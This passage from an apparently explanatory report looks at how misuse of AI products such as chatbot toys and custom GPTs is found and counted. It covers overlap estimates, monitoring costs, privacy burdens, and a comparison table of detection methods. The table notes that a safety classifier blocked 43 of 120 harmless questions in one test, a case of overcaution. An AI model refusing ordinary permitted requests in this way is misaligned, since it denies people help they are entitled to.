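The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a product on one list is no more or less likely than any other product to be on the second. This is seldom true, because popular products attract both testers and complaints. Suppose there are 200 offending products, of which 50 are popular. Testers find half of the popular ones and a tenth of the others, while reports cover 40% of the popular ones and about 7% of the others. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 products, but they would share about 11.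 The formula would then give a total of 109, just over half the true number.

One list can also include cases that came from another. PIRG's tests lead to news stories, which incident databases collect. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after a tip from OpenAI, so anyone who counted it as two independent discoveries would underestimate how much misuse neither company finds.

Other problems make the estimate too high. Testers mostly find faulty products, while providers' records are better at revealing misuse by end users, so their lists may have little in common. A provider may also list an account number where a tester lists a plush rabbit, and nobody may notice the match. If people missed three of the six matches in the first example for this reason, the estimate would double to 400. If a shop withdraws a toy after a test, customers also have less chance to report it.

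The formula also leaves out products that neither method could find, such as one that a company sells privately and runs on its own copy of an open-weight model. A third list can help show whether the first two are independent, but it may well miss the same products.

### What monitoring costs, and who pays

Staff time usually costs more than computing. Testing the 782 custom GPTs cost about $10 in model fees, and a Clio run costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In the earlier example, a classifier raised 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones in a million requests. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm at $40 an hour, the review would cost about $6,800, or roughly $70 for each case of misuse found.

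Checking more often quickly becomes expensive. Testing 20 toys for three hours each, also at $40 an hour, costs $2,400 a round. Monthly rounds would cost $28,800 a year and add an average wait of 15 days. Weekly rounds would cut the wait to three and a half days but cost $124,800 a year. It would probably be better to crawl the toys' shop pages, app versions and privacy policies every day and retest a toy when any of them changes. A few scheduled tests would still be necessary, because a toymaker can switch models on its server without changing any of these.

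Outside testers and crawlers risk losing access, and a provider that wants to search old traffic may have to refuse customers' requests for zero data retention.

Monitoring mostly intrudes on the privacy of end users, and a child talking to a toy can't meaningfully agree to it. Stein and Dunlop suggest that consumer products may need less monitoring of conversations than industrial ones, and mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents. Under such a limit, finding misuse in toys would probably depend more on test purchases, which don't expose any child's conversations. Tamkin and colleagues point out that reading conversations is also repetitive and can distress reviewers.

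The burden of monitoring often falls on people who didn't cause the problem. Consumer groups pay to test toys that the makers should have tested, and volunteers supply much of the AI Incident Database. Providers pay for classifiers, but honest developers and their customers have to deal with the false alarms. It would be fairer for toymakers to fund regular test purchases, as long as somebody else chose the testers.

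### The methods side by side

Entries in italics are judgements. The rest are measurements, documented facts or legal deadlines, and many come from a single study or case.

| Method | Coverage | Typical delay | Cost | Misuse it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 343,122 custom GPTs in one collection; *few privately sold products* | *Half the time between crawls* | 821 GPTs collected in under 25 minutes; *low* | *Forbidden products that advertise openly* |
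| Test purchases | 782 GPTs in one study, seven toys in another | *Half the time between tests, longer for rare faults* | About a cent per GPT; *hundreds of dollars per toy* | *Faults that ordinary customers could meet* |
| Usage records | *Most direct API accounts, often without the product's name* | *Days* | *Little computing, some staff time* | *Stolen keys and unauthorised resale* |
| Classifiers | *All the traffic they run on* | *Seconds for a block, days for a ban* | 43 of 120 harmless questions blocked in one test; *mostly false alarms and their review* | *Harms that somebody has already described* |
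| Clustering | Customers with about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic, in one sample | *Days for a safety run*; about seven months from conversations to paper in the research pilot | About $49 per 100,000 conversations, plus staff | *Coordinated misuse across many accounts* |
| Provider investigations | *A small number of serious cases* | Ten days to map the espionage campaign after detection; *often months in all* | *A lot of skilled staff time* | *Organised campaigns* |
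| Incident databases | 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database by spring 2026; *mostly harm that reaches the press* | Three to six months for one entry; *days for automated collections once the press reports it* | Free to search; *a lot of volunteer time* | *Harm that happens outside the conversation* |
| Legal reporting duties | Mainly makers of the largest models | Usually up to 15 days by law | *Compliance staff* | *Serious incidents that a company already knows about* |
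| Enforcing API terms | One of five providers asked about the product at sign-up | About a day after publication for Kumma | *Low for the provider, high for a suspended developer* | *Forbidden products whose makers answer honestly* |
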